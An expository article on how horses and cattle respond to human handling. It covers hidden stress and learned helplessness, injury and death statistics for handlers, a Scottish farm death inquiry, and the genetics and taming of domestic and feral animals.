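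The researchers found no significant relationship between how quickly horses crossed and their heart rate, heartbeat variability or eye temperature. If willing horses were calmer, the faster ones should have had lower heart rates, more variable heartbeats and cooler eyes. The correlations with heart rate were 0.25 for the tarpaulin and 0.22 for the streamers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Horses that refused by planting their feet also had similar readings to those that backed, swung sideways or reared, although a handler might call the first group stubborn and the second frightened.

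Squibb and colleagues suggest that the horses that crossed were responding to the rope rather than the tarpaulin. Trainers aim for this, because a horse that responds reliably to its handler is safer than one that responds to whatever is on the ground. The horses that refused may have learned that refusing works, because earlier handlers lost patience or got scared.

The paper gives less evidence of hidden fear than its title suggests. The horses' eyes were on average slightly cooler after each test than before it, so by Yarnell's measure the average horse was not stressed. Half the horses crossed the tarpaulin in 4 to 17 seconds, which left little variation in crossing time to explain. The results do suggest that a handler can't tell how stressed a horse is from how readily it crosses. This includes horses that refuse, since some of them showed little physical sign of stress.

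### Rarey and Cruiser

The horses in these trials wore only a halter and rope. In 1858 the American horse tamer John Rarey used much stronger restraint on Cruiser, an English stallion so dangerous that his owner kept him shut in a small brick stable. According to Ohio Cooperative Living's *Horse whisperer*, Lord Dorchester bet Rarey a hundred pounds that he couldn't tame Cruiser within three months. Rarey tamed him in three hours, and both men rode him that day.

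EQUUS's *John Soloman Rarey* describes how Rarey bound up one foreleg of a resisting horse with a leather strap. A horse on three legs can hop but can't run away or kick properly. Rarey could then use a second strap to pull the other foreleg from under the horse, so that it dropped to its knees, struggled and eventually lay down. While it lay there, he sat beside it, stroked it and talked to it.

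This is flooding. The horse may have learned that a person's touch is harmless, that struggling is useless, or both, and the people watching could not tell which. Rarey judged whether a horse was calm by how still it stood. In a letter printed in American Heritage's *Man Who Could Talk Horse*, he described sitting on a wild colt in front of Queen Victoria and beating a drum "with fury" while the colt stood quietly and showed no sign of fear. Yarnell's horses are a reason to doubt that Rarey could have seen the colt's fear if it was afraid.

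Cruiser's later behaviour counts a little against the idea that he had just given up. He carried two riders within hours, and Wellcome Collection's *John Solomon Rarey with the stallion 'Cruiser', observed by onlookers* calls him docile when Rarey took him to the United States. But a showman's success with one famous horse can't settle the question. An article in the magazine Household Words, on Dickens Journals Online, called it "a case of taming, not training" and mentioned other men who had done the same. Some trainers still lay difficult horses down. The Horse's *Learned Helplessness in Horses* warns that this can damage muscles, and that lying down may be the animal's last defence rather than a sign of submission.

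### What the experiments on dogs and rats found

The idea that an animal can learn to give up comes from the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) describe their 1967 experiment, in which they strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them electric shocks. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Maier and Seligman paired each of these with a dog that received exactly the same shocks but whose panel did nothing. Eight more dogs received no shocks. The next day, each dog went into a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had controlled the shocks learned this as easily as those that had received none, but six of the eight that had lacked control never escaped. Pain alone can't explain this difference, because both of the shocked groups had received the same shocks.

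Maier and Seligman define control in terms of probability. An animal has control over an outcome, such as the end of a shock, if there is some action for which:

P(outcome | action) ≠ P(outcome | no action)

An outcome is uncontrollable if nothing the animal does changes its probability. A rider who pulls equally hard whatever the horse does makes the pressure uncontrollable for the horse.

About 150 dogs went through inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969. Two thirds became helpless, and the rest escaped normally. The helpless dogs could still move. At the end of the session, a dog that had sat through one shock after another would often bound across the box and out if someone opened the door on the far side.

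Seligman and Maier first thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. They now believe that passivity is the default and that animals learn that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the evidence, mostly from rats that could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Prolonged shocks activate cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, which increases fear and inhibits escape. If turning the wheel works, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats still learned to turn the wheel, but later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. When researchers activated it in rats without control, those rats later escaped well.

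If horses are similar, enough fear or discomfort could make a horse passive unless it finds something that brings relief, even if no handler has taught it that struggling is useless. Releasing pressure at the right moment would then protect the horse as well as train it. In male rats, early experience of control protected against the effects of later uncontrollable shocks for weeks, but the same task didn't protect female rats.

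The effect usually lasts only two or three days, so it doesn't easily explain why some horses seem dull for months, or why Durier's two-year-olds, which people had handled at birth, were inactive. Baratta and colleagues also report that stress hormones rise just as much in animals that have control as in those that don't, so a high cortisol reading can't show that a horse is helpless.

### Whether horses become helpless

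In *Is there evidence of 'Learned Helplessness' in horses?*, Hall, Goodwin and colleagues (2008) found many situations that might make horses learn helplessness. Some trainers leave a horse overnight with one leg tied up. Some trainers of western show horses spur the horse forward while holding it back with the bit, so nothing it does brings relief. Beginners at riding schools may accidentally do the same thing, repeatedly but more mildly. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of the "bomb-proof" horses people choose for beginners are quiet because they have given up, rather than because they are relaxed.

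They conclude that the evidence for learned helplessness in horses is anecdotal and that there is little scientific work on it. This is more cautious and more accurate than their statement elsewhere that horses probably do show signs of it.

A proper test would use three groups of horses, as the experiment with dogs did. Horses in the first group could end steady pressure from a halter by stepping forward. Each would have a partner in the second group that felt the same pressure for the same time whatever it did. The third group would feel no pressure. The next day, in a different place, all the horses would have to learn a new way to end a different mild pressure. The result would point to helplessness only if the second group did worse than both of the others. Hall and colleagues also suggest measuring how much interest a horse takes in new objects and whether it has lost its capacity for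 pleasure. There seems to be no published experiment with all three groups in horses. Pressure mild enough to be ethical might be too mild to have any effect.

### Withdrawn horses in riding schools

In *Towards an Ethological Animal Model of Depression?* (2012), the French researchers Fureix, Jego and colleagues looked for horses that already seemed to have given up. They watched 59 riding-school horses in their stables for half an hour each. Fourteen (24 percent) at some point stood with the neck stretched out level with the back, eyes open and staring, and ears fixed, nearly always backwards. These spells lasted 17 to 97 seconds. A resting horse, by contrast, lowers its neck and half closes its eyes.

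The withdrawn horses were less likely than the others to react when a person suddenly appeared at the stable door. Their cortisol was also lower after a day's work, with a median of 6 nanograms per millilitre of blood compared with about 11 in the others. Fureix and colleagues see a resemblance to human depression, in which people may lose interest in their surroundings and some have low cortisol.

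They also report that withdrawn horses were less sensitive to touch and more anxious about a strange object, but the evidence is weaker. Seven of the 14 withdrawn horses were highly sensitive to touch, compared with 32 of the other 45. Five of the 14 reacted strongly to the object, compared with 11 of the 45. They tested each group separately instead of comparing the two. A direct comparison gives p values of roughly 0.15 for touch and 0.4 for the object, so chance could easily explain both differences.

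All 14 were French Saddlebreds, and 13 came from the same school, where 45 percent of the horses were withdrawn. Something about that school may have caused the problem, or the breed may be prone to it. The researchers also note that the posture puts extra weight on the front legs and may be a sign of chronic pain.

Later work adds some support. Fureix, Beaulieu and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating anhedonia in a non-conventional species*, found that withdrawn horses ate less sugar, which suggests that they had lost some pleasure in it. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056) after adjusting for how much hay the horses ate and how slow they were to try scented food. The Horse reports that withdrawn horses also paid less attention than their stablemates to sounds the group played. Animal welfare researcher Georgia Mason suggests in Horse Sport's *out of the darkness* that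 such horses may have stopped responding because they have little control over their lives. This is possible, but none of these studies tested it by varying how much control the horses had.

### Four reasons to stand still

A horse may keep still because it has habituated, because people have trained it to, because it has frozen in fear or because it has given up. Learning theory and the animal experiments suggest how these should differ:

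| State | Why the horse keeps still | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Habituated | The thing no longer frightens it | Heart rate near its resting level; the horse eats, looks around and stays when the rope is slack |
| Trained | Standing still has brought release or reward | It responds to light signals, but heart rate or cortisol may be high |
| Frozen | It is too frightened to move | Tense muscles and a raised head; it ignores food and light signals |
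| Given up | Nothing it has tried has helped | It doesn't leave when it could, and it is slow to learn in other situations too |

These are expectations rather than a validated test. A horse can also be in more than one state at once. For example, a horse trained to stand may also be frightened.

No single physical measurement separates the four. Researchers took raised cortisol as a sign of stress in the clipped horses and low cortisol as a sign of depression in the withdrawn ones. Both could be right, since prolonged stress can weaken the hormonal response, so a single cortisol reading is hard to interpret. Heart rate rises with movement and pleasant excitement as well as stress. Eye temperature rose with cortisol in Yarnell's trial (a correlation of 0.68), but it did not correlate with behaviour there or in Squibb's. It helps to compare each horse with its own resting levels and to use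 several measures together.

A horse that is standing still can show stress in its face. In *Effect of transportation and social isolation on facial expressions of healthy horses*, Lundblad, Rashid and colleagues filmed pain-free horses before and during a journey and time alone. Swedish experiments of this kind have found that stressed horses raise their upper eyelids and inner brows, show more of the whites of their eyes, flare their nostrils and move their ears more. But horses moved their ears much less once they were wearing a twitch, and withdrawn horses hardly moved theirs at all. A horse that moves its ears a lot may therefore be worried but still paying attention, and one that keeps them still can be in a worse state.

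Pain is just as hard to see as stress. Squibb and colleagues cite a study in which horses' behaviour at a clinic did not predict how badly they were injured. Vets use facial expressions to recognise pain, but stress can produce some of the same expressions and sedatives can alter them. The British vet Sue Dyson developed a checklist of 24 behaviours for ridden horses. A horse that shows eight or more of them is probably in pain.

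Equipment can also suppress signs of stress. *Infrared Thermography in the Study of Animals' Emotional Responses* describes an experiment in which horses with very tight nosebands largely stopped chewing, licking and yawning while their heart rates and eye temperatures rose. They resumed chewing, licking and yawning once the noseband came off. A judge who saw only the horses' quiet mouths might have rewarded them for it.

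One way around these problems is to give the horse a choice. Hall and colleagues describe a test in which riders rode 15 horses through a Y-shaped maze. One arm led to work in rollkür, a posture with the neck bent sharply towards the chest, and the other to work in an ordinary posture. Once the horses had learned which arm led to which posture, 14 of the 15 chose the ordinary one significantly more often. This method can reveal a dislike that an obedient horse wouldn't otherwise show, but it won't work on a horse that has stopped making choices.

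### When stillness is calm

Horses can habituate, and training can reduce their fear as well as hide it, so the evidence above does not mean that quiet horses are usually suffering. In the pilot study *From the Horse's Perspective* (2021), horses took the same fear and handling tests before and after a period of training. They resisted about as much as before, but their heart rates were lower. When a stranger led them round an obstacle course, their maximum heart rate averaged 77 beats a minute after training, down from 113. A handler judging by behaviour alone would have missed the improvement. All the horses had some form of training, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and repeating the tests may explain part of the change.

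Behaviour and physical measures sometimes agree. *Living the good life?*, a 2024 review, reports that horses that leaned into a massage or otherwise seemed to relax also had lower heart rates. Yarnell and colleagues note that horses object less to clipping if people first get them used to the noise. Trained responses may also help horses habituate, since a horse that lets someone lead it up to a frightening object can learn that the object is harmless. But Squibb and colleagues cite research on police horses that found no significant habituation after repeated exposure to frightening things.

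### Why a still horse may suddenly react

Handlers often say that a horse exploded without warning. If the horse had habituated, something new may have startled it, since a horse that ignores clippers on its neck may still fear them on its belly. If it was standing still because of training, its fear may have grown until it outweighed the habit of obeying. A restless horse shows its growing fear, so the handler can stop, but handlers are likely to carry on and stay close to a quiet one, and some get hurt as a result.

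A horse that has frozen may bolt as soon as it sees a way out or something touches it. A horse that has given up may not stay passive either, since the helpless dogs didn't when someone opened the door. This reasoning fits what is known about fear, but no one seems to have tested whether quiet horses with high cortisol or heart rates cause more accidents than other quiet horses.

A handler can roughly check whether a quiet horse is relaxed by switching off the clippers, stepping back and slackening the rope. A relaxed horse will probably stay put or look for hay. A horse that lets out a breath, shakes itself or tries to leave was probably just putting up with the clippers, and the handler can start again with the noise further away.

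## Handlers injured and killed by horses and cattle

Deaths and hospital admissions are the best record of when handlers fail to control horses and cattle. Nobody counts the times an animal does what its handler wants, but officials usually investigate when a horse or cow kills somebody.

### Deaths from cattle

In Great Britain, cattle killed 14 farm workers and 12 members of the public in the five years to March 2025, according to figures from the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), cited by a Scottish judge, Wallace (2026), in *Determination into the death of David Coutts Dixon Ewan*. Countryfile's *Fear not! Here's how to stay safe while walking near cows* (2026) gives the same total of 26 for animals of all kinds, and reports that HSE thinks a "significant number" of these deaths probably involved cattle. Cattle may therefore have killed slightly fewer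 than 26 people, though Wallace notes that they are almost always responsible when an animal kills someone on a farm.

In the year to March 2026, livestock killed two workers and one member of the public, out of 29 deaths in farming, forestry and fishing, according to *NFU urges culture change following latest fatality figures* (Stephens, 2026). HSE describes these figures as provisional. Numbers this small vary a lot from year to year, and in 2022/23 HSE listed injury by an animal as the most common cause of death in farming. In July 2026, a man in his seventies died after an incident with cattle on a Norfolk estate, according to FarmingUK's *Man in 70s killed in cattle incident at National Trust estate* (2026).

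IBTimes UK's *Health and Safety Executive declare cows 'deadliest large animal in Britain'* gives an earlier HSE count of 74 people killed in 15 years, 56 of them farm workers and 18 walkers. Both counts average about five deaths a year. Deaths of workers fell from 3.7 to 2.8 a year, while deaths of other people doubled from 1.2 to 2.4, although the two counts may not define these groups in the same way.

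Cattle caused or contributed to 108 farming deaths in the United States from 2003 to 2007, or about 22 a year, according to *Fatalities Caused by Cattle*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also examines 21 deaths in Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska from 2003 to 2008. Individual bulls caused ten of the 21, individual cows six, and several cattle together five. Only about 2 percent of American cattle are breeding bulls, so a bull is far more dangerous than a cow. On Australian farms, bulls caused 15 of the 31 deaths from cattle between 2001 and 2020, almost the same share as in the four American states.

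The American investigators judged that the animal had struck the victim on purpose in 16 of the 21 cases. In the other five, cattle crushed the victim against something solid or knocked a gate into them. The judgement about purpose is unreliable because the investigators used newspaper reports outside Iowa, and nobody witnessed some of the attacks. A cow that tramples a person while trying to escape can look much like one that means to attack. The newspapers also missed about a third of the deaths in the other three states.

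Seven of the victims were working with cattle in pens or chutes, five were moving or sorting them, and three were loading them. These jobs put pressure on cattle and often leave them little room to get away. Three more victims were feeding cattle, and three were in open pasture. Half the victims were 65 or older, but the youngest, an eight-year-old boy, was crushed against a squeeze chute while helping to castrate cattle.

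### Deaths and injuries from horses

Horses kill more people than cattle do in Australia, mostly by throwing them. Coroners recorded 222 deaths involving horses between 2001 and 2021, nearly a third of all deaths involving animals, according to ScienceAlert. Kids News puts the figure for cows and bulls at 92, and reports that 36 percent of the horse deaths happened during trail or general riding and 15 percent in racing. On farms alone, horses killed 75 people between 2001 and 2020. Of these, 56 fell while riding, and the other 19 were on the ground and were kicked, trampled, or injured while leading a horse.

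Nonfatal injuries are more evenly divided between riding and handling. *The Challenges of Using Horses for Practical Teaching Purposes in Veterinary Programmes* reports that up to half happen off the horse. Between 2001 and 2003, US emergency departments treated about 103,000 people a year for horse-related injuries, and about two thirds of them had been riding.

The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare counted 5,032 hospital admissions for injuries from livestock in 2021–22. Horses had bitten or struck 1,117 of these patients, and cows had injured 639. Many of the rest were probably riders who fell. SafeWork NSW's *Horse-related injuries* estimates that one Australian worker goes to hospital every day because of a horse, and that for each worker hurt, horses hurt ten other people. British figures are harder to compare because the Health and Safety Executive counts only work-related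 deaths, which leaves out most people who ride for pleasure.

### Counts and rates

Australia has far more cattle than horses, yet horses kill more than twice as many people there. People ride horses, often at speed, while most cattle spend most of their lives with nobody near them, so the higher death toll is not evidence that horses are worse tempered. A fair comparison would need the number of hours people spend with each animal, which hardly anyone records.

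A rough estimate in a report published by AIHW in 2000 is that horse riders are injured about once per 1,000 hours of riding, a higher rate than for motorcycling. At that rate, someone who rides four hours a week would average about one injury every five years. The estimate is old, and such rates depend heavily on what counts as an injury. Racing has better data because officials record every ride. In Australia in the early 2000s, jockeys fell in about 0.4 percent of rides in flat races and about 5 percent of rides in jump races.

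HSE's *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* reports 22 deaths in British farming, forestry and fishing, or 8.09 per 100,000 workers, which implies a workforce of about 270,000. If the workforce was similar in the previous five years, cattle killed about one in every 100,000 of these workers each year. That is nearly three times the average British worker's risk of dying at work from any cause, which is 0.37 per 100,000. Many of these workers never handle cattle, so the risk must be higher for those who do.

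Yet deaths are very rare relative to the number of animals. The United States had about 95 million cattle in the mid-2000s, so roughly one person died each year for every four million cattle. Human control of cattle works in nearly every encounter, but a farmer can't be sure it will work in the next one.

Fewer deaths don't necessarily mean better control. Animals killed about ten people a year on Australian farms around 1990 and about five a year between 2017 and 2020, but over the same period many farmers replaced horses with motorbikes and other vehicles. Vehicles also kill people, including eight in British farming in 2025/26, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

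### How people get hurt

Official records often contain little information about why an animal hurt someone. Horse Sport described an analysis of deaths from falls in which the listed cause was simply the horse in 90 percent of cases. Individual cases and research on behaviour are more informative.

Many people are hurt because they are in the way of a frightened animal. Starling, McLean and McGreevy (2016) argue in *The Contribution of Equitation Science to Minimising Horse-Related Risks to Humans* that horses are often at their most dangerous when they are trying to escape. A frightened horse may not notice a person in its path, and if it can't get away, it may charge, strike or bite.

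An animal as large as a cow can kill a handler just by changing direction in a narrow space, even if no one has frightened or provoked it. In Iowa in 2005, a 65-year-old man was helping his son sort beef cattle for loading when one turned into him and crushed him against the barn door. He stopped breathing immediately.

Cows defending calves may come towards even a person who has left them plenty of room. In Missouri, a cow knocked down and trampled a 65-year-old woman who was removing a dead newborn calf from a pasture. In December 2025, a court fined a Cornish farmer over an attack on a walker. An inspector said afterwards that the walker had taken all the right precautions, and that even calm cattle can become aggressive if they think their calves are in danger (HSE's *Cornish farmer fined after cow attacks left walkers fearing for their lives*).

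Dogs seem to increase the danger. Of the 18 walkers in HSE's earlier count, 17 had dogs with them. Calculating the risk would require knowing how many people walk through cattle fields without a dog, but it is unlikely that 17 in 18 walkers have one. The usual advice is to keep a dog on a lead near cattle but let it go if the cattle attack.

Bulls often continue to attack after the person is down. A 63-year-old Iowa farmer was bringing cows in for milking when a bull butted him repeatedly, pinned him against a fence and stamped on him. His family knew the bull was dangerous. In seven of CDC's 21 cases, the bull or cow had been aggressive before. Another Iowa farmer died after a bull that his family had bottle-raised attacked him, which fits the evidence that hand-reared bulls can be more dangerous.

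Pain can make a normally quiet animal kick, for example when someone touches a sore leg. It can also worsen a frightened animal's behaviour, so Starling and colleagues advise against punishing a horse for trying to escape. Punishment may stop one dangerous behaviour, but the horse is still frightened and may try another.

Riders can also cause accidents by giving unclear or conflicting signals. In dressage, the same pull on the reins may mean slow down, turn or arch the neck, and riders use their legs for several purposes too. Starling and colleagues suggest that a confused horse may try bucking, rearing or bolting.

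### A farmer's death at Ferniebrae

On 16 June 2025, a lorry came to collect three cattle for slaughter from David Ewan, an 87-year-old farmer near Stonehaven, Scotland. His daughter was on her way to help load them, but the driver was early and Ewan decided to load them himself. The cattle had to walk up a passage about 30 feet long and 4 to 5 feet wide, with a stone wall on one side and a plank fence on the other. The driver had parked the lorry so that its ramp was the only way out at the far end.

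Two of the cattle walked into the lorry. The third came up the passage fast, spun round as it moved from the shade of the shed into the light, and ran back towards Ewan. The driver shouted a warning, then found him on the ground with a head injury. He died that evening.

Wallace faulted the passage for being wide enough for the animal to turn round and for having no refuge. The only gate in the fence was wired shut. A fit person could have climbed the planks, but Ewan had poor eyesight and could not move quickly. Wallace concluded that Ewan might have lived if he had waited for help.

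The change in light may have made the animal turn, which would fit Grandin's advice on even lighting, but Wallace thought it could equally have been the lorry. The cattle lived in a field and were wary of people. Their mother was known to be "flighty", and Ewan had kept her against advice because she produced good calves.

Ewan had farmed all his life, and the driver had seen him load cattle there about 18 months earlier. His experience and the passage were enough to keep him safe as long as the cattle kept walking forward, but when one turned, only a barrier or a quick escape could have protected him.

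A second Scottish inquiry came to a similar conclusion. Gordon Chalmers, 78, died in October 2024 after a cow trampled him while he was sorting cattle in a shed. The sheriff found that working from behind a gate might have prevented the accident, according to *FAI Determination with a precaution published following farmer's death*, from Scotland's prosecution service (COPFS). But when a cow killed 83-year-old Fraser Johnstone as he fed milk to a calf, a sheriff found no precaution Johnstone could reasonably have taken, FarmingUK reports.

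### Avoiding a contest with the animal

*A Critical Review of Horse-Related Risk* (Thompson, McGreevy and McManus, 2015) criticises safety advice for dealing mostly with how to avoid being kicked, bitten or crushed instead of how to control the risk. The criticism is fair for riders, who can't keep their distance from the horse. For people on the ground, however, avoidance is a large part of control. Farmers castrate most male cattle, send many dangerous animals to slaughter, and use steel barriers to separate themselves from the rest. The number of deaths is low partly because people choose which animals to handle and rarely face one without a barrier.

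Castration removes the main source of testosterone, and farmers have long used it to make male animals easier to handle. On Australian farms, bulls killed 15 people and steers six, although farms generally keep many more steers than bulls. Steers are also usually younger, so castration may not explain the whole difference. In an American survey from the 1980s, 20 to 30 percent of castrated horses still behaved like stallions towards other horses, though few were aggressive towards people.

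Artificial insemination lets dairy farmers breed cows without keeping a bull. Dairy bulls killed four of the 21 people whose deaths CDC studied during feeding or milking, which could not have happened on farms without bulls. No one seems to have measured how many lives the practice has saved. The safety benefit is less clear with beef cattle, because someone has to gather and restrain each cow, and many of the people in CDC's study died doing that kind of work.

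Farmers can also get rid of individual animals that threaten people. Removing the seven animals known to be aggressive might have prevented up to a third of the deaths in CDC's study. That is an upper limit because a replacement could also have attacked someone, and relatives may be more likely to remember warning signs after a death. To protect walkers, the law in England and Wales similarly bans dairy bulls over ten months old from fields crossed by public footpaths, and allows other bulls there only with cows or heifers.

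HSE advises keeping people and cattle apart in cattle yards and, where that isn't possible, giving the handler a way to go "over, under, behind or through" a barrier. This makes sense because 23 of the 31 Australian deaths happened in cattle yards and more than three quarters of the victims were 60 or older. An 80-year-old can get through an escape gap more easily than over a fence. But the case for these features is based on investigations of deaths, and there seems to be no study comparing death rates on farms with and without them.

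### Helmets and training

The evidence for helmets is stronger than for most precautions. American research published in 1995 found that injured children who had been wearing helmets had fewer and less severe brain injuries than those who hadn't. Riders who wear helmets may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference, but a helmet does absorb part of the blow.

Australian farm deaths are sometimes cited to make the same case, but they don't measure how well helmets work. Of 29 riders who died of head injuries and whose helmet use was known, eight had worn one. That count leaves out the riders who fell and survived. If about a quarter of all farm riders wore helmets, the figures would look the same even if helmets did nothing. Helmets also can't protect a rider's chest when a horse falls on it.

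To prevent falls, Starling and colleagues argue for equitation science, which applies learning theory and knowledge of horses' natural behaviour to training. Besides well-timed release, its principles include giving each signal only one meaning and asking for one response at a time. The researchers also tell trainers to avoid setting off flight responses, because horses that have learned to flee from something may do so again long after they seem to have got over it.

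The reasoning is sound, since it follows from well-tested rules of learning, and a horse that stops reliably should be safer than one that doesn't. But Starling and colleagues acknowledge that few data test the principles separately, partly because other training methods share some of them. They also think it would be hard to justify encouraging riders to abandon safer methods for a trial, but a trial wouldn't require that. Researchers could add lessons on signals and timing at half of a group of riding schools, leave the others to teach as usual, and compare falls per 1,000 hours of riding.

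## Feral horses and cattle, and catching them again

Feral horses and cattle descend from domestic animals but live without human management, so they help to separate the effects of breeding from those of handling. The first generation born in the wild should be easy to approach if breeding alone makes these animals manageable, but wary if each animal has to learn to accept people.

### How feral animals treat people

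Mustangs, the feral horses of the American West, descend from horses that Spanish colonists brought and from later ranch and cavalry stock. Most live far from people and run from them. Australia's feral horses, called brumbies, generally keep their distance too. Nobody seems to have measured how many generations either population took to become wary.

Some feral horses on Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland and Virginia, have learned to approach tourists for food, and sometimes bite or kick them.

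Feral cattle vary just as much. They have lived in New Mexico's Gila Wilderness since the 1970s, according to AGDAILY. Source New Mexico's *Federal appeals court dismisses New Mexico Cattle Growers’ lawsuit* reports that the US Forest Service removed 756 over the years, only one of which had a brand. Ranchers normally brand their calves, so nearly all of these cattle had probably grown up without handling. The Forest Service called them aggressive towards visitors, according to Fortozo's *Court upholds Gila feral cattle removal* (2025). That is an official's description rather than a measurement, and hikers are more likely to report a cow that threatens them than one that runs away.

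Farmers in Hong Kong abandoned their draught cattle at about the same time (Barbato, Reichel and colleagues, 2020, *A genetically unique Chinese cattle population shows evidence of common ancestry*). About 1,000 feral cattle now live in urban areas there, according to *The genome landscape of Hong Kong feral cattle*, and many let people walk past them. The two populations come from different breeds, but the most likely reason they behave differently is that the Hong Kong cattle meet harmless people every day.

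The white cattle of Chillingham, in northern England, have lived in an enclosed park for at least three centuries. Wardens give them hay in winter but don't handle them. In 1790 the naturalist Thomas Bewick wrote that they galloped off at the sight of a person, wheeled round, came back tossing their heads and stopped 40 or 50 yards away. He also printed a story about a man who found a hidden two-day-old calf and stroked its head. The calf pawed the ground, bellowed and charged at his legs.

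A calf that young can have learned very little about people, so the story suggests that some defensive behaviour is inborn. But this is only one anecdote, and a newborn calf on an ordinary ranch might do the same. There is even less evidence for the tradition that the herd kills any calf a person has touched.

### What breeding changed in horses

*The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes* (Librado, Khan and colleagues, 2021) used 273 ancient horse genomes to trace modern domestic horses to the lower Volga and Don rivers, in what is now southern Russia. From about 2000 BCE, these horses spread rapidly and replaced almost all others in Eurasia.

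Two parts of the genome stood out as different in the horses that spread. One is next to the gene GSDMC, whose variants are associated with chronic back pain in humans. The other is a long region of chromosome 3, where the strongest signal lies closest to the gene ZFPM1. In mice, ZFPM1 helps serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem develop. Prolonged, inescapable shocks activate the same kind of cells in rats. Mice without a working copy of ZFPM1 are anxious, so Librado and colleagues suggest that breeders favoured horses that were more docile and coped better with stress.

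In *Selection at the GSDMC locus in horses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tracked 266 genetic markers through time to estimate when these changes happened. Selection near ZFPM1 began about 5,000 years ago. Strong selection at GSDMC followed about 4,750 years ago, and the favoured variants were common by about 4,150 years ago. ZME Science's *A single mutation made horses rideable and changed human history* describes a rise in frequency from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

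That is very fast for such a large animal. Let p be the share of gene copies in the population that are the favoured variant, and s the breeding advantage that each copy gives. In a simple model, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of 1 + s every generation, so after t generations:

pₜ/(1 − pₜ) = (1 + s)ᵗ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

A rise from 1 to 99 percent multiplies the odds by about 9,800. For that to happen in 600 years, each copy would need an advantage of about 13 percent per generation if a generation lasts eight years, or 5 to 6 percent if it lasts three and a half.

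*Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia* (Librado, Tressières and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many generations of mutation and genetic reshuffling separated 475 ancient horses from their common ancestors. The average time between generations over the past 15,000 years was about 7.4 years, but it fell to about 3.5 around 2200 BCE. Some of the horses also had closely related parents, which is rare in the wild. People were evidently choosing which horses bred and breeding them young.

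The evidence about the horses' bodies is stronger than the evidence about their temperament. According to *Animal domestication*, from the French research agency CNRS, mice with a modified GSDMC gene had flatter spines and better coordination, and the gene also affects body shape in horses. Nobody can test how ancient horses reacted to strangers, so the case for docility depends on what ZFPM1 does in mice and on the assumption that it was the gene under selection, rather than one of the many others in the same region.

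People may have ridden horses before these variants became common. Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026) argue in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* that domestication was a long process and that people rode several genetically distinct kinds of horse. Part of their evidence is that some skeletons of the Yamnaya, steppe herders who lived between about 3200 and 2600 BCE, have bone changes that may come from habitual riding. Librado and colleagues accept that people may have ridden before 2200 BCE but think it stayed local.

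If Anthony's team is right, training came first and breeding made it easier. Some version of that seems likely anyway, because breeders can't choose the best riding horses until somebody has tried to ride them. Ludovic Orlando, who led the genome research, says in Horse Journals' *Genetic Mutations Made Horses Gentle* that training methods also mattered but left no trace in the DNA.

### Five cattle on Amsterdam Island

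Bollongino and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the cattle of Europe and the Near East descend from only about 80 female aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle. The last aurochs died in 1627, so nobody can compare how aurochs and modern cattle behave. But feral cattle show what happens when people stop choosing which animals breed.

In 1871 a farmer from Réunion gave up on settling Amsterdam Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, and left five cattle behind. By 1952 there were about 2,000. *Genomic Reconstruction of the Successful Establishment of a Feralized Bovine Population* (Gautier, Micol and colleagues, 2024) analysed DNA from 18 of their descendants and confirmed that the herd had only about five founders. Roughly three quarters of the herd's ancestry was European, closest to the Jersey breed, and the rest was zebu.

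Cows and young lived in groups, and many adult males lived apart until the breeding season. Observers also reported that the animals had become fierce. Gautier and colleagues looked for genetic variants that had spread unusually fast on the island. Of the 17 candidate genes they found with known functions, 15 play some part in the nervous system. The researchers suggest that natural selection changed the cattle's behaviour within a few generations.

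This is possible, but the link to fierceness is weak. In a herd with five founders, chance alone can make a variant common, and many genes that act in the nervous system also have other functions. A calf that never meets a person may grow up fierce without any genetic change. The best test would have been to rear some of the island's calves by hand alongside ordinary calves, but the authorities eradicated the herd in 2010.

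### Catching and gentling mustangs

The US Bureau of Land Management is responsible for most mustangs. Its contractors often use a helicopter to drive a band between two long fences that narrow towards a corral. The pilot mostly stays back so that the horses don't exhaust themselves, then moves in close near the entrance. There, a handler may release a trained horse that runs into the corral, and the mustangs follow it. The method relies on both the horses' flight zone and their tendency to follow each other.

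The alternative is to put feed or water inside a pen, let the horses get used to going in, and then shut the gate. The BLM planned to catch horses and burros (feral donkeys) this way near Las Vegas starting in March 2026, according to its notice for the *2026 Spring Mountains Complex wild horse and burro bait and water gather*.

The US Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that about 1.2 percent of horses and burros died or had to be put down during gathers. Grant County Beat's *Area closure to be lifted March 1* reports that about half of the Gila cattle removed by people on the ground died from stress or self-inflicted injuries. The Gila is rugged and the cattle were scattered, so the higher death rate doesn't show that feral cattle are harder to control than feral horses.

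A newly caught mustang is dangerous to touch. The BLM requires adopters to keep an untamed adult behind a six-foot fence and tells them not to turn it out in a large field until it accepts handling. The trainer usually begins in a small pen, stepping towards the horse and retreating when it stands still or turns to look. Some trainers first touch the horse with a long pole. Once the horse accepts a hand, it learns to wear a halter, yield to the rope, lift its feet and eventually carry a saddle. A farm-bred foal learns the same lessons, but an adult mustang is much stronger and has learned to run from people.

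Trainers can prepare a feral horse for riding in months. In the Extreme Mustang Makeover, a competition that began in 2007, trainers had about 100 days to turn an unhandled mustang into a horse they could ride in front of a crowd. Prisoners in several western states have trained mustangs for sale in about four months. But the competition attracted skilled trainers, and a horse that performs well for its trainer after 100 days may not be safe for a beginner.

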